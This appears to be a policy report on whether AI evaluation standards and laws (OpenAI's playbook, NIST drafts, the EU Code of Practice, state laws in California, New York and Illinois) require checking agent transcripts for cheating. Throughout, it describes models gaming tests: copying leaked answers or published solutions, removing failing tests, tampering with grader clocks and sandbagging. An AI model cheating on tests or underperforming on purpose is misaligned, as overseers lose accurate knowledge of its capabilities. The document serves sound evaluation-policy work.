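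Companies also differ in where a reader would look for a description of checks. According to its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summaries in model cards. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is an example of the first, and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is an example of the second. Someone who read only a model card could miss an explanation in the longer report.

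Developers don't all test for the same things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assigns levels for cyber, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers biology and chemistry, cyber, and loss of control. The capability assessment in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers cyber, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

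Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) separates knowledge questions about cybersecurity from agent tasks, where checks for cheating matter most. Grok 4.20 can also work as a group of agents. When it does, one agent might find a leaked answer and another might submit it, so a reviewer who read only the second agent's log would see nothing wrong.

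## Voluntary reporting standards and official guidance

Developers largely choose what to put in a system card, which is one reason their descriptions of transcript checks vary so much from test to test. Several groups have published voluntary guidance that could make these descriptions more consistent. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to look for cheating and to report how they looked. An international network of government institutes also tells evaluators to look for cheating, but doesn't ask them to publish how they looked. The summary checklist of a detailed standard for chemical and biological tests doesn't mention cheating.

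### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

Researchers from METR, GovAI, SecureBio, Stanford and elsewhere wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its summary checklist has 28 questions, some of which are alternatives. The questions cover topics including the threat a test relates to, the grading, the model's setup and how the developer interpreted the results. Developers can use the checklist to write a report, and outsiders can use it to grade one.

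The standard covers only the quality of reporting. A poor test can therefore do well if the developer describes it fully, and none of the 28 questions is about reviewing runs for cheating. A developer could satisfy the whole summary checklist without saying whether anyone had looked. Five of the items come close:

| Item in the summary checklist | How it could help | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
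| Quality control for the grading criteria | Shows whether the marking scheme is sound | A sound scheme still accepts a copied answer |
| Comparison of an automatic grader with people or other graders | Shows whether the marks are reliable | All the graders may agree that a copied answer is correct |
| Results under alternative testing conditions | Could reveal a drop when the model has no internet access | The developer chooses which conditions to try |
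| Time allowed for interpreting results before deployment | Limits how many transcripts staff could have read | Doesn't show whether they read any |
| Notable disagreements over interpretation | Could reveal that someone questioned a pass | Only helps if someone looked |

The item on automatic graders is the easiest to mistake for a check on cheating. Suppose an agent finds the answer key in a leftover file and submits the right answer. The automatic grader marks it correct, and so does an expert who sees only the answer. The developer can truthfully report perfect agreement between the grader and the expert, even though the result doesn't measure the model's knowledge of biology.

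The gap probably exists because the first version covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology, where a test is often a set of questions. A model that can only write an answer has no files to search and no grading program to tamper with. It may have memorised the answers, but a transcript rarely shows that. An item on transcript review would therefore have mattered much less for these benchmarks than for a cyber test.

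That reason is weaker now that biology tests also include automatically scored design tasks, such as Anthropic's DNA screening test with its unreliable grader.

According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be "relatively straightforward". Most of the items would carry over, since readers of a cyber score also need to know the number of tasks, the model version and the uncertainty. But cyber and AI research tests mostly use agents, so an extension would need at least one new item on how the developer checked successful runs for cheating.

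When details are too dangerous to publish, the standard has the developer give them to an independent third party, such as AISI, and include a statement from that party in its report. This approach would also work well for reporting checks for cheating. An outside reviewer could read the 17 OSS-Fuzz runs in which Mythos 5.1 earned the top score and state how many were free of cheating, without revealing any of the attacks.

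*STREAM (ChemBio)* describes another proposal, the Audit Cards that Staufer and colleagues put forward in 2025. These cards record an evaluation's resource limits, such as access to computing and data, and its independent review, such as audit trails or peer review. An audit trail could show that someone had read the transcripts, but readers would still need to know whether that person was looking for cheating. Leaderboards, system cards and papers report results in different formats. Evaluation cards, proposed in 2026, address this with a shared format, which makes missing information easier to notice.

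### What OpenAI asks of outside evaluators

OpenAI comes closest to asking evaluators both to check for cheating and to describe how they did it. In its May 2026 playbook, it tells them to review samples for reward hacking and other problems every time they run an assessment. For tests where a model's abilities as an agent matter, it also says that future standards should require evaluators to explain how they looked for these problems and how confirmed cases affected the scoring or interpretation.

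Repeating the check each time is sensible because new models might find new ways to cheat, as NIST points out in CAISI's advice on transcript review. But the instruction to "review samples" is ambiguous. It could mean reading a selection of runs or reading all of them, since OpenAI also uses "samples" for individual runs when it discusses refusals. An evaluator that read 20 transcripts out of 1,000 could reasonably say it had followed the instruction.

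OpenAI lists five problems that evaluators should look for. Two of them, refusals and sandbagging, make a model look less capable than it is. Cheating is spread across the other three:

| OpenAI's category | Cheating it includes | Other problems it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Using a shortcut in the task or the scoring | None |
| Contamination | Finding the answer during the test, for example by browsing | Answers in the training data |
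| Broken problems | Using an answer file or a later version of the code that the testers left in the environment | Tasks that are unsolvable or unfairly scored |

An evaluator could therefore report that it found no reward hacking and still have counted passes that a model got by looking up the answer, because that lookup would be contamination under OpenAI's definitions. All of the successful cheating that CAISI found on Cybench was of this kind. A reader should check that the evaluator looked for all three.

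OpenAI's advice on contamination also works better against memorised answers than against answers found online. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts solving it. Private tasks help with both problems, but the memory test would not catch a model that didn't know the answer at the start and found it online later, which only the transcript would show.

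Evaluators who followed the playbook would tell readers how they checked for cheating, which passes they disqualified and how much the result depended on those decisions. OpenAI doesn't ask them to report the check's error rate, although it does ask how many runs were compromised by refusals. An evaluator could therefore describe its monitor in detail without disclosing that it misses, for example, 40% of cheating.

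OpenAI's reporting on sandbagging is a good example of giving readers both a reassuring result and a reason to be cautious about it. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it believed that a high score might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those runs, compared with none of the comparison runs. A cyber report could do the same by giving the number of passes and how many of those passes reviewers disqualified.

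### Why stronger testing needs more checking

Much of the playbook is about elicitation, which means setting up a test so that a model performs as well as it can. An evaluator might give the model better tools, let it retry failed steps, or raise its token limit. OpenAI cites a test by AISI in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%.

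This is good advice for finding dangerous capabilities, because a real attacker may also be willing to spend more. But a longer run with more tools gives the model more chances to find a shortcut as well as a real solution, and it can produce a transcript ten times as long. Nothing suggests that cheating caused the improvement in AISI's test, but evaluators can't tell from a rising score alone whether a model is hacking better or cheating more successfully. Those who put effort into elicitation should therefore expect to put effort into transcript review too.

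Elicitation can also favour cheating unintentionally. Evaluators often try several prompts and keep the one that gives the best score. A prompt may score best because it happens to encourage the model to search for published solutions. METR has noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators that compare prompts should therefore check passing runs for cheating before choosing a prompt, as well as after the final run.

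OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each successful solution, which helps readers judge whether an attack is affordable. Undetected cheating can also distort this number, making an attack look cheaper than the evidence supports. Suppose an evaluator spends $5,000 on 100 runs and the model passes ten, so each pass costs $500. If four of those passes came from cheating, each legitimate pass costs about $833.

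### Limits of OpenAI's playbook

The first limit is a broad exception. OpenAI wants evaluators to provide all these details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It doesn't say who decides what is confidential or ask evaluators to tell readers when they have left something out. If a report doesn't mention transcript checks, readers can't tell whether nobody checked or someone removed the description.

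Evaluators may have good reasons to keep transcripts secret, but these rarely apply to a sentence about how the transcripts were checked, for example that two people read every passing run and rejected three. The exception would do less damage if OpenAI had added a requirement to disclose omissions, as METR's later terms with Anthropic allowed, or the statement from an outside party that *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends.

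The playbook is also written for third-party evaluators, not for developers reporting on their own tests. OpenAI never argues that developers' scores are less vulnerable to cheating, and there is no obvious reason they would be. Developers publish many of the most important scores and have a stronger interest in the results than outside testers do. If an evaluator has to explain how it checked for reward hacking in a cyber test, there is at least as good a case for a developer to do the same in its system card.

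OpenAI says it intends the recommendations to inform national and international standards. Governments were already working on some of these.

### The International Network's advice on cheating

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, along with the European Union. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached what NIST (2026) called a preliminary consensus on evaluation practices. A later meeting, in Seoul in July 2026, coincided with the completion of their first best practice guidance, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

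The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators that run existing tests with automatic grading. It includes a warning that models may exploit loopholes by searching for answers online, removing tests that their code fails, or finding solution files. The Network recommends that evaluators:

- turn off internet access where the task doesn't need it
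- isolate the test environment carefully
- use language models to scan transcripts for cheating
- compare the scanner's findings with human labels on a representative sample

The last step is valuable, but a representative sample is a poor way to measure how much cheating a scanner misses. If 1% of runs involve cheating, a random sample of 200 will contain about two cases, and a scanner that misses half of all cheating would still catch both a quarter of the time. To measure the miss rate, the evaluator would need to add known cases of cheating, such as those in METR's MALT dataset.

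The Network also tells evaluators to read transcripts themselves, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". This helps them find refusals, misread instructions and formatting errors, which can all cause failures. But it could miss every case of successful cheating, as could AISI's reading of failed runs.

The Network also suggests comparing results with the scores that developers report, and investigating large differences, to discover whether a model is running with a faulty setup. This comparison is much less useful for detecting cheating. If a model copies the same published solutions in both tests, the two scores will match, and both will be too high.

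The advice on keeping records is more helpful. The Network wants evaluators to keep complete logs of what the model received, wrote and did, keep the logs of any model that graded the answers, and record the versions and settings involved. Evaluators can then search old runs again after someone discovers a new kind of cheating, which is how CAISI found its cases.

#### Agent tests are outside its scope

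The Network excludes agent evaluations from the guidance, although it says many of the practices also apply to them. It refers evaluators to other documents, including METR's example protocol and a draft from NIST, for the additional problems agents raise.

The Network's advice on cheating is most relevant to tests of agents, which its guidance doesn't officially cover. Its examples of loopholes mostly involve agents, and a model that answers multiple-choice questions can't remove a failing test or search a folder for the solution. An evaluator running a simulated cyberattack would do well to follow the advice anyway, but wouldn't violate the guidance by ignoring it.

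#### Reporting awareness but not cheating

More significantly, the Network asks for more disclosure about test awareness than about cheating. If a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, the Network recommends that evaluators report this alongside the results and discuss how it might affect their validity. Cheating is covered only by a general instruction to document any problems found, consider rerunning the affected parts, and record any fixes. An evaluator could follow that instruction by keeping an unpublished internal file.

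It is hard to justify treating cheating less strictly than test awareness, because its effect is usually easier to report. A reviewer who finds a cheated pass can remove it and recalculate the score, whereas it is hard to tell how much a model's awareness of a test changed its score. The Network leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope, which may explain why it says little about reporting in general. But it made an exception for awareness and could have done the same for cheating.

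### NIST's draft and the release of transcripts

The documents that the Network recommends for agent tests include NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices by CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers language models and agents. Its main readers are technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, including developers and outside testers, so it could reach the people who write system cards.

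NIST does not appear to have finalised the draft of AI 800-2. As of December 2026, its news list showed no final version, although NIST had announced two later documents in the series, on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring AI after release.

The NIST AI 800-2 draft treats transcripts partly as something to share. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices for debugging an evaluation, sharing its details and data, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. The sharing practice includes releasing transcripts, which the draft classes as an "emerging practice". NIST asked commenters which practices were still emerging and which were established, so it may change that label.

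The Princeton University researchers strongly support releasing transcripts and want NIST to treat it as a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe and follows rules. They had used a language model to check complete transcripts from a customer-service test for broken rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which the final scores alone would not have revealed.

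Releasing transcripts would let outsiders check for cheating themselves, as users of the SWE-bench leaderboard did. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities have the strongest reasons to withhold transcripts, so a practice that depends on release may lead to no disclosure for these tests. CAISI's earlier advice to describe how transcripts were reviewed suits this field better.

According to Princeton University, NIST's draft also suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual test items as well as overall averages. This smaller recommendation might be easier to follow. Item results would let readers see which tasks a score depends on and notice oddities, such as a model that fails the easy tasks but passes several of the hardest, though they would not reveal cheating directly. If the evaluator later disqualified a pass, readers could also work out how the score should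 change.

NIST is collecting comments until 22 February 2027 on another draft, SP 2400-801, about uplift, or how much AI improves what people can do. Uplift studies often compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. In these studies, a check for cheating would also have to cover the participants, because someone in the second group who secretly used a chatbot would make the AI's contribution look smaller.

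### Canada's advice on what to tell readers

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a post by ISED, Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development. It is Canada's contribution to a series by members of the International Network, and it applies to everyone who evaluates AI, including developers.

ISED wants evaluators to explain a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. It doesn't mention models cheating, but its recommendation on automated methods would cover much of what a reader needs. ISED says evaluators who used such methods should disclose this and explain how, and how far, people audited the methods for accuracy. Its example is a language model that makes systematic mistakes when counting refusals.

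A monitor that looks for cheating is also an automated method, so the same reasoning applies to it. An evaluator that followed this advice would have to say that it used a monitor and how people had tested the monitor. But the advice only applies if there was a monitor, so an evaluator that never looked for cheating would have nothing to disclose, and readers might not notice the omission.

ISED also recommends confidence intervals, but these can't replace a check for cheating. In ISED's example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If the model had cheated on ten of the 83, its corrected score would be 73%, just outside the interval. Like METR's intervals for Sol, this one doesn't account for doubt about which successes should count.

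The note is more careful than OpenAI's playbook about what to withhold. ISED lists datasets with dangerous content, insights from attacks on a model's safeguards, and test questions that could end up in training data. A description of a transcript check usually contains none of these. If naming the exact shortcut would reveal something about a private test, the evaluator can describe it generally, for example as an answer left in a configuration file.

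ISED also distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer, each of which can receive a different level of detail. A publisher could tell the public how many passes it reviewed and rejected, give a government institute the transcripts, and send the developer a full account of the loopholes. ISED says expectations should rise with the system's potential impact and risk, so expectations for dangerous capability tests would be high.

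### How the documents compare

Of the main documents, the Network's has the most practical advice on finding cheating, OpenAI's has the clearest request for disclosure, and ISED's has the most useful rules on secrecy. An evaluator could combine them into a good report, but nothing requires it to. It could also follow all three documents' recommendations on cheating without publishing how much cheating its check misses. The Network wants evaluators to test their scanners but doesn't ask them to publish the results, and ISED asks how thoroughly people audited an automated method but doesn't specifically request an error rate.

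| Document | Who it is for | Look for cheating? | Disclose the check? | Agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Developers and evaluators | No, it covers reporting only | No item in the summary checklist | Not the focus of version 1 |
| OpenAI's playbook | Third-party evaluators | Yes, in every assessment | Yes, including the effect on the score, unless confidential | Covered |
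| International Network's guidance | Third-party evaluators | Yes, with tested scanners | No, only a general instruction to document problems | Out of scope, though many practices apply |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Includes a practice on debugging | Encourages releasing transcripts, as an emerging practice | Covered |
| ISED's note | All evaluators | Not mentioned | Only as part of general advice on automated methods | No separate advice on cheating |

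## The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, like the standards and guidance above, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Developers that follow the Code must tell the Commission's AI Office a good deal about their evaluations and send it some of the transcripts. The Code doesn't mention cheating by name, though, and it entitles the public to much less information than the AI Office.

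### Legal standing

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The current cut-off is 10^25 computing operations in training, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under Article 55 of the Act, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is vague about how they should do this, but Samwald, Bengio and colleagues give the details in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

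The Commission published the Code in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) describes the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the Act and says that signing it brings more legal certainty than other methods. CSET says regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but the safety chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's duties in some other way.

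Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai, two of the Chinese developers whose models CAISI tested, is on the Commission's list.

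The Commission's powers took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU postponed some other parts of the Act, and 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

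The AI Office has started using its powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, which included additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The text of the Code appears not to have changed since 2025. In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* still treated a revised Code as a possible future step.

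### What developers must report

Before releasing a model in the EU, a signatory has to write a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.3 of the Code sets out what this must contain about evaluations:

- all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- descriptions of the tasks, how the developer ran and scored the tests, and how it got the best performance out of the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a "sufficiently large number" more if the AI Office asks
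- any individual transcripts that materially affect the understanding of a risk

This is more than most system cards contain. The last item could be especially useful when a conclusion depends on a few runs. For example, Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 was a step up in developing attacks rested partly on 17 top-scoring OSS-Fuzz runs. There is a good case for giving the AI Office the transcripts of runs like these, even if they aren't in a random sample.

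Developers must describe how they scored a test, and this should also reveal some checks for cheating. If a developer reads its successful runs and reclassifies three as failures, that is part of its scoring. But a developer that never looked for cheating could truthfully write that a program compared each submitted flag with the correct one. That description would be complete, and the AI Office would have to notice that it did not cover how the model found the flags.

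Measure 10.1 also requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, and to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. The AI Office can ask for both. A decision to count cheated runs as passes could well be a key decision. The ten-year rule doesn't clearly cover the transcripts themselves, although a developer that deleted them early couldn't supply more samples on request.

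### Does the Code already require a check for cheating?

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Under the Code, results are internally valid if they are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from flaws in method that could undermine them. They are externally valid if they are a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

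A score that includes copied flags seems to fail this standard, though a developer could argue that the score is accurate "in the evaluation setting" because the model did submit the correct flags there. Even if that argument worked, the score would still lack external validity, because copied flags don't show whether the model can break into a server that nobody has written about.

The Code also gives examples of how a developer might demonstrate internal validity. One is "detailed inspection of trajectories and other outputs", where a trajectory is essentially what other sources call a transcript. Reading transcripts is only one option, however. Others include using large samples, repeating tests under different conditions and keeping test questions out of the training data, and a developer could do all three without detecting copied flags.

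Appendix 3.4 is less helpful. It requires adequate engineering support for inspecting results, and mentions software bugs and refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". It doesn't mention cheating or anything else that might raise them. Appendix 3.2 also tells developers to minimise the risk of testing a model too weakly, and Measure 4.1 gives the same problem as an example of why they need a safety margin. The focus on low estimates makes sense in a document about preventing harm.

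The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by the AI Office, shows one way to interpret provisions like these, though it covers a different part of the Code, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk. Its interpretation draws on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, related law and the purpose of the provision. It also draws on proportionality and the principle that a legal provision should have some practical effect.

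Applied to internal validity, these methods favour a duty to check:

- **Ordinary meaning.** A grader that accepts copied answers is a flaw in method, and it undermines the result.
- **Surrounding text.** The silence in Appendix 3.4 is weak evidence against a duty, because the Code introduces the examples there with "including", which its glossary defines as the start of a non-exhaustive list. Measure 3.2 also requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. METR, CAISI and AISI have all searched transcripts for cheating, so it is hard to describe an agent evaluation without such a search as state of the art.
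- **Purpose.** The Code itself calls for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A developer can't assess a risk well if it doesn't know whether the model attacked the server or searched the web.

Appendix 3.2 may offer another argument, because it requires developers to minimise the risk of "model deception" during evaluations. Its example is sandbagging, but the glossary defines deception more broadly, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. A model that slowed down the scoring program's clock to make its code look faster, as in METR's example, might fit that definition, but one that openly searched for a walkthrough probably wouldn't.

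The case against an enforceable duty is that the Code doesn't tell developers how to check for cheating. It doesn't define cheating or specify how many runs to read or how many cases a monitor may miss. GovAI finds that the existing requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks and report them to the AI Office. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar complaint about safety claims in general. She argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation but don't have to disclose this as a decision.

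Any fine would also have to be based on the Act, because the Code is voluntary. The Commission would have to persuade a court that a developer broke a general duty to evaluate its models by omitting a check that neither the Act nor the Code describes. That would be a difficult first case to bring, especially if the cheating had made the model look more dangerous than it was.

On the more plausible reading, developers must make sure cheating hasn't materially distorted their results, but this duty is too loosely defined to support a fine except in an extreme case, perhaps one where a developer knew many of its passes were cheated and reported the score anyway. The duty to describe the check is weaker still, because it depends on how much detail "how the developer scored the tests" implies.

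The AI Office can ask a developer which runs it reviewed, how, and what it found, without having to win this argument in court. It could also settle the question for all developers by issuing guidance, since the Code says it should be interpreted in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. A short statement that internal validity includes checking successful agent runs for cheating would be enough, without a new version of the Code.

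### What five transcripts can reveal

The AI Office can also look for cheating itself, starting with the random samples in each Model Report. If a share p of all runs involves cheating, the chance that five random runs include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^5

| Share of runs with cheating | Chance of at least one in five runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
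| 4.8% | 22% | 61 |
| 7.8% | 33% | 37 |
| 14.1% | 53% | 20 |

The 4.8% figure is CAISI's rate of successful cheating on CVE-Bench. The two higher figures, from AISI's study, are rates of attempted cheating and include failed attempts, so the chance of seeing a cheated pass would be lower than the last two rows suggest. All the figures assume that the reader recognises cheating every time.

Five transcripts are a poor test of whether a particular score is sound. If 1% of runs involved cheating, the AI Office would see no sign of it 95% of the time. It is more likely to find cheating somewhere in a whole report. With five transcripts from each of 20 evaluations and the same 1% rate, it would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. It could then ask for more samples from that evaluation, but it would have no particular reason to ask for more from those whose samples happened to look clean.

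The samples would be more likely to include a cheated pass if they came only from successful runs. If a model passes 20% of its runs and cheats in a tenth of those passes, 2% of all runs are cheated passes. Five runs chosen at random from the whole test would have a 10% chance of including one, compared with 41% for five chosen from the passes. The Code asks for random samples without distinguishing between passes and failures, but the AI Office could request extra transcripts from the passes.

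The AI Office could also request enough transcripts to rule out low rates of cheating. At 10,000 words each, 299 transcripts would take one person about 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read for a single evaluation. Soares reports that the AI Office's safety team has 38 people. The team could use a monitor to do some of the reading, but would then need to know how much cheating the monitor missed.

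Developers can check transcripts for cheating more easily than the AI Office can, because they already have every transcript. The Code's samples are meant to help the AI Office interpret the results independently, and they do that well. An official who reads five runs will understand much better what a "successful attack" involved. But the samples can't replace a developer's own check.

### Tests by outside evaluators

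The Code generally requires developers to have independent external evaluators test their models too. The developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs from these tests without the evaluators' express permission. This keeps the tests from leaking into future training data, but it also prevents the developer from checking the transcripts for cheating unless the evaluators agree. The evaluators are therefore mainly responsible for the check.

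The Code requires developers to give evaluators enough time and access to do their work. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, covering design, debugging, running and analysis. Access includes the model's reasoning where appropriate. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, although its evaluation may not have been the external one Anthropic relied on under the Code.

The AI Office is also working out who should run these tests. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October 2026, reports on a workshop about scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Experience in checking transcripts for cheating would be a sensible qualification to include.

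### When a developer must correct its report

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. One example in the Code is a development suggesting that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate".

Discovering that a model had cheated might not trigger this duty. If a developer finds that cheating raised a cyber score from 40% to 60%, its assessment was inaccurate, but the corrected score makes the model look less dangerous and strengthens the case for releasing it. The developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to update the report, even though the AI Office has the wrong score.

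The duty would be clearer if the cheating had hidden a risk, for example if a developer counted cheated runs as failures and later discovered that the model could do the same tasks without cheating. A corrected score could also matter for a newer model, because the Code lets developers skip some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

For its most capable models, a developer must also normally send an updated report every six months, with a changelog that explains what changed and why. This could reveal corrections that Measure 7.6 would otherwise miss. However, no update is needed if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed since the last report or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

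### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Developers must give the AI Office the full Model Report by the time they release a model, redacted only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version. That version doesn't have to include the evaluation results or the transcripts, so the AI Office may not see either until after the release.

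Developers have to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All results relevant to systemic risk | A high-level description, if necessary |
| How the developer ran and scored the tests | A description | Nothing specified |
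| Transcripts | At least five per evaluation, plus important individual runs and more on request | Nothing specified |
| How the developer checked for cheating | Not listed, but the AI Office can ask | Nothing specified |
| Corrections | An updated report with a changelog | An updated summary, if necessary |

CSET criticises these limits because they reduce public scrutiny of developers' safety practices. The AI Office can receive transcripts confidentially, so it is a better recipient for them than the public. But the Code doesn't require developers to publish even harmless details, such as how they checked the transcripts.

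Developers usually publish far more than the Code requires. Their system cards contain detailed scores, which researchers, customers and other governments use. The Code doesn't require the cards to explain how anyone checked those scores, even when the developer has explained it to the AI Office. Readers also can't assume that the AI Office has examined a score just because it received the transcripts.

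Independent researchers could fill part of the gap. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could repeat a published test, read the transcripts and report how often the model cheated. But because they would be checking new runs, they wouldn't learn how many of the developer's original passes came from cheating.

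The AI Office is considering a closer form of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could read the original transcripts. The proposed topics include what the evaluators should be allowed to publish about their methods and evidence, and whether they should tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions.

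## United States laws and bills

The United States has no federal law on reporting dangerous capability tests, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to publish their results. None of the three mentions transcripts or cheating, so a developer can comply without explaining how it checked its scores. Some of their general duties come close to requiring such an explanation, particularly a ban on misleading statements about risk. New York's regulator may be able to add a disclosure rule without new legislation.

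### What developers must publish

The three laws follow the same template, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's cut-off. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Evaluators such as METR and AISI don't train such models, so the laws don't cover the scores they publish.

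A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, uses outside testers and decides whether to release a model. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can put this information in a system card.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
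|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| What developers publish about tests | Summaries of assessments, results and outside involvement | The same | The same, in a machine-readable format |
| Rule on transcript checks | None | None | None |
| Who can seek penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
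| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer could publish a very short summary, reporting that its model solved 60% of the tasks on a cyber benchmark and stayed below the company's threshold, without answering any of the five disclosure questions. It could also describe an outside tester's involvement by reporting that the tester had ten days of access, without saying whether anyone read the transcripts. Anthropic's September card describes a check for only one of four cyber benchmarks, but it contains far more than these laws seem to require.

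State agencies receive little more than the public does. Large developers must send them summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. No state requires developers to submit sample transcripts, as the EU does.

The rules on redactions are better. A developer that removes something from a published document to protect trade secrets or security must describe what it removed and why, as far as possible, and must keep the original for five years. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators has no such requirement. But if a developer never wrote about its transcript checks, it has nothing to redact, and readers would see no sign of the omission.

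A regulator could use the laws' definition of catastrophic risk to argue for checking transcripts. The laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition excludes risks from information a model outputs if people could find substantially the same information elsewhere.

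A developer therefore can't tell if a pass is evidence of a risk the law covers without knowing whether the model copied a published solution. This is an inference, and the laws don't require developers to check for copying. The exclusion concerns information, so it might not apply to an agent that uses a published attack on a real server.

### Could publishing an inflated score break the law?

California's *SB 53* (2025) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York and Illinois have nearly identical bans. All three exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

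Suppose a developer reports that its model passed 60% of a set of cyber tasks. Its staff know that a third of those passes came from copied solutions, so the corrected score is 40%. It would be false for the developer to write that the model "can break into 60% of the servers". Writing only that the model "scored 60%" would be literally true but may still mislead, because readers will take the score as a measure of hacking ability.

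The Attorney General would then have to show that the error was material. This is harder, as under the EU Code, when the error made the model look more dangerous than it was, although the ban isn't limited to statements that understate risk. The case would be stronger if the developer had used an older model's inflated score to argue that a new model was only slightly more capable.

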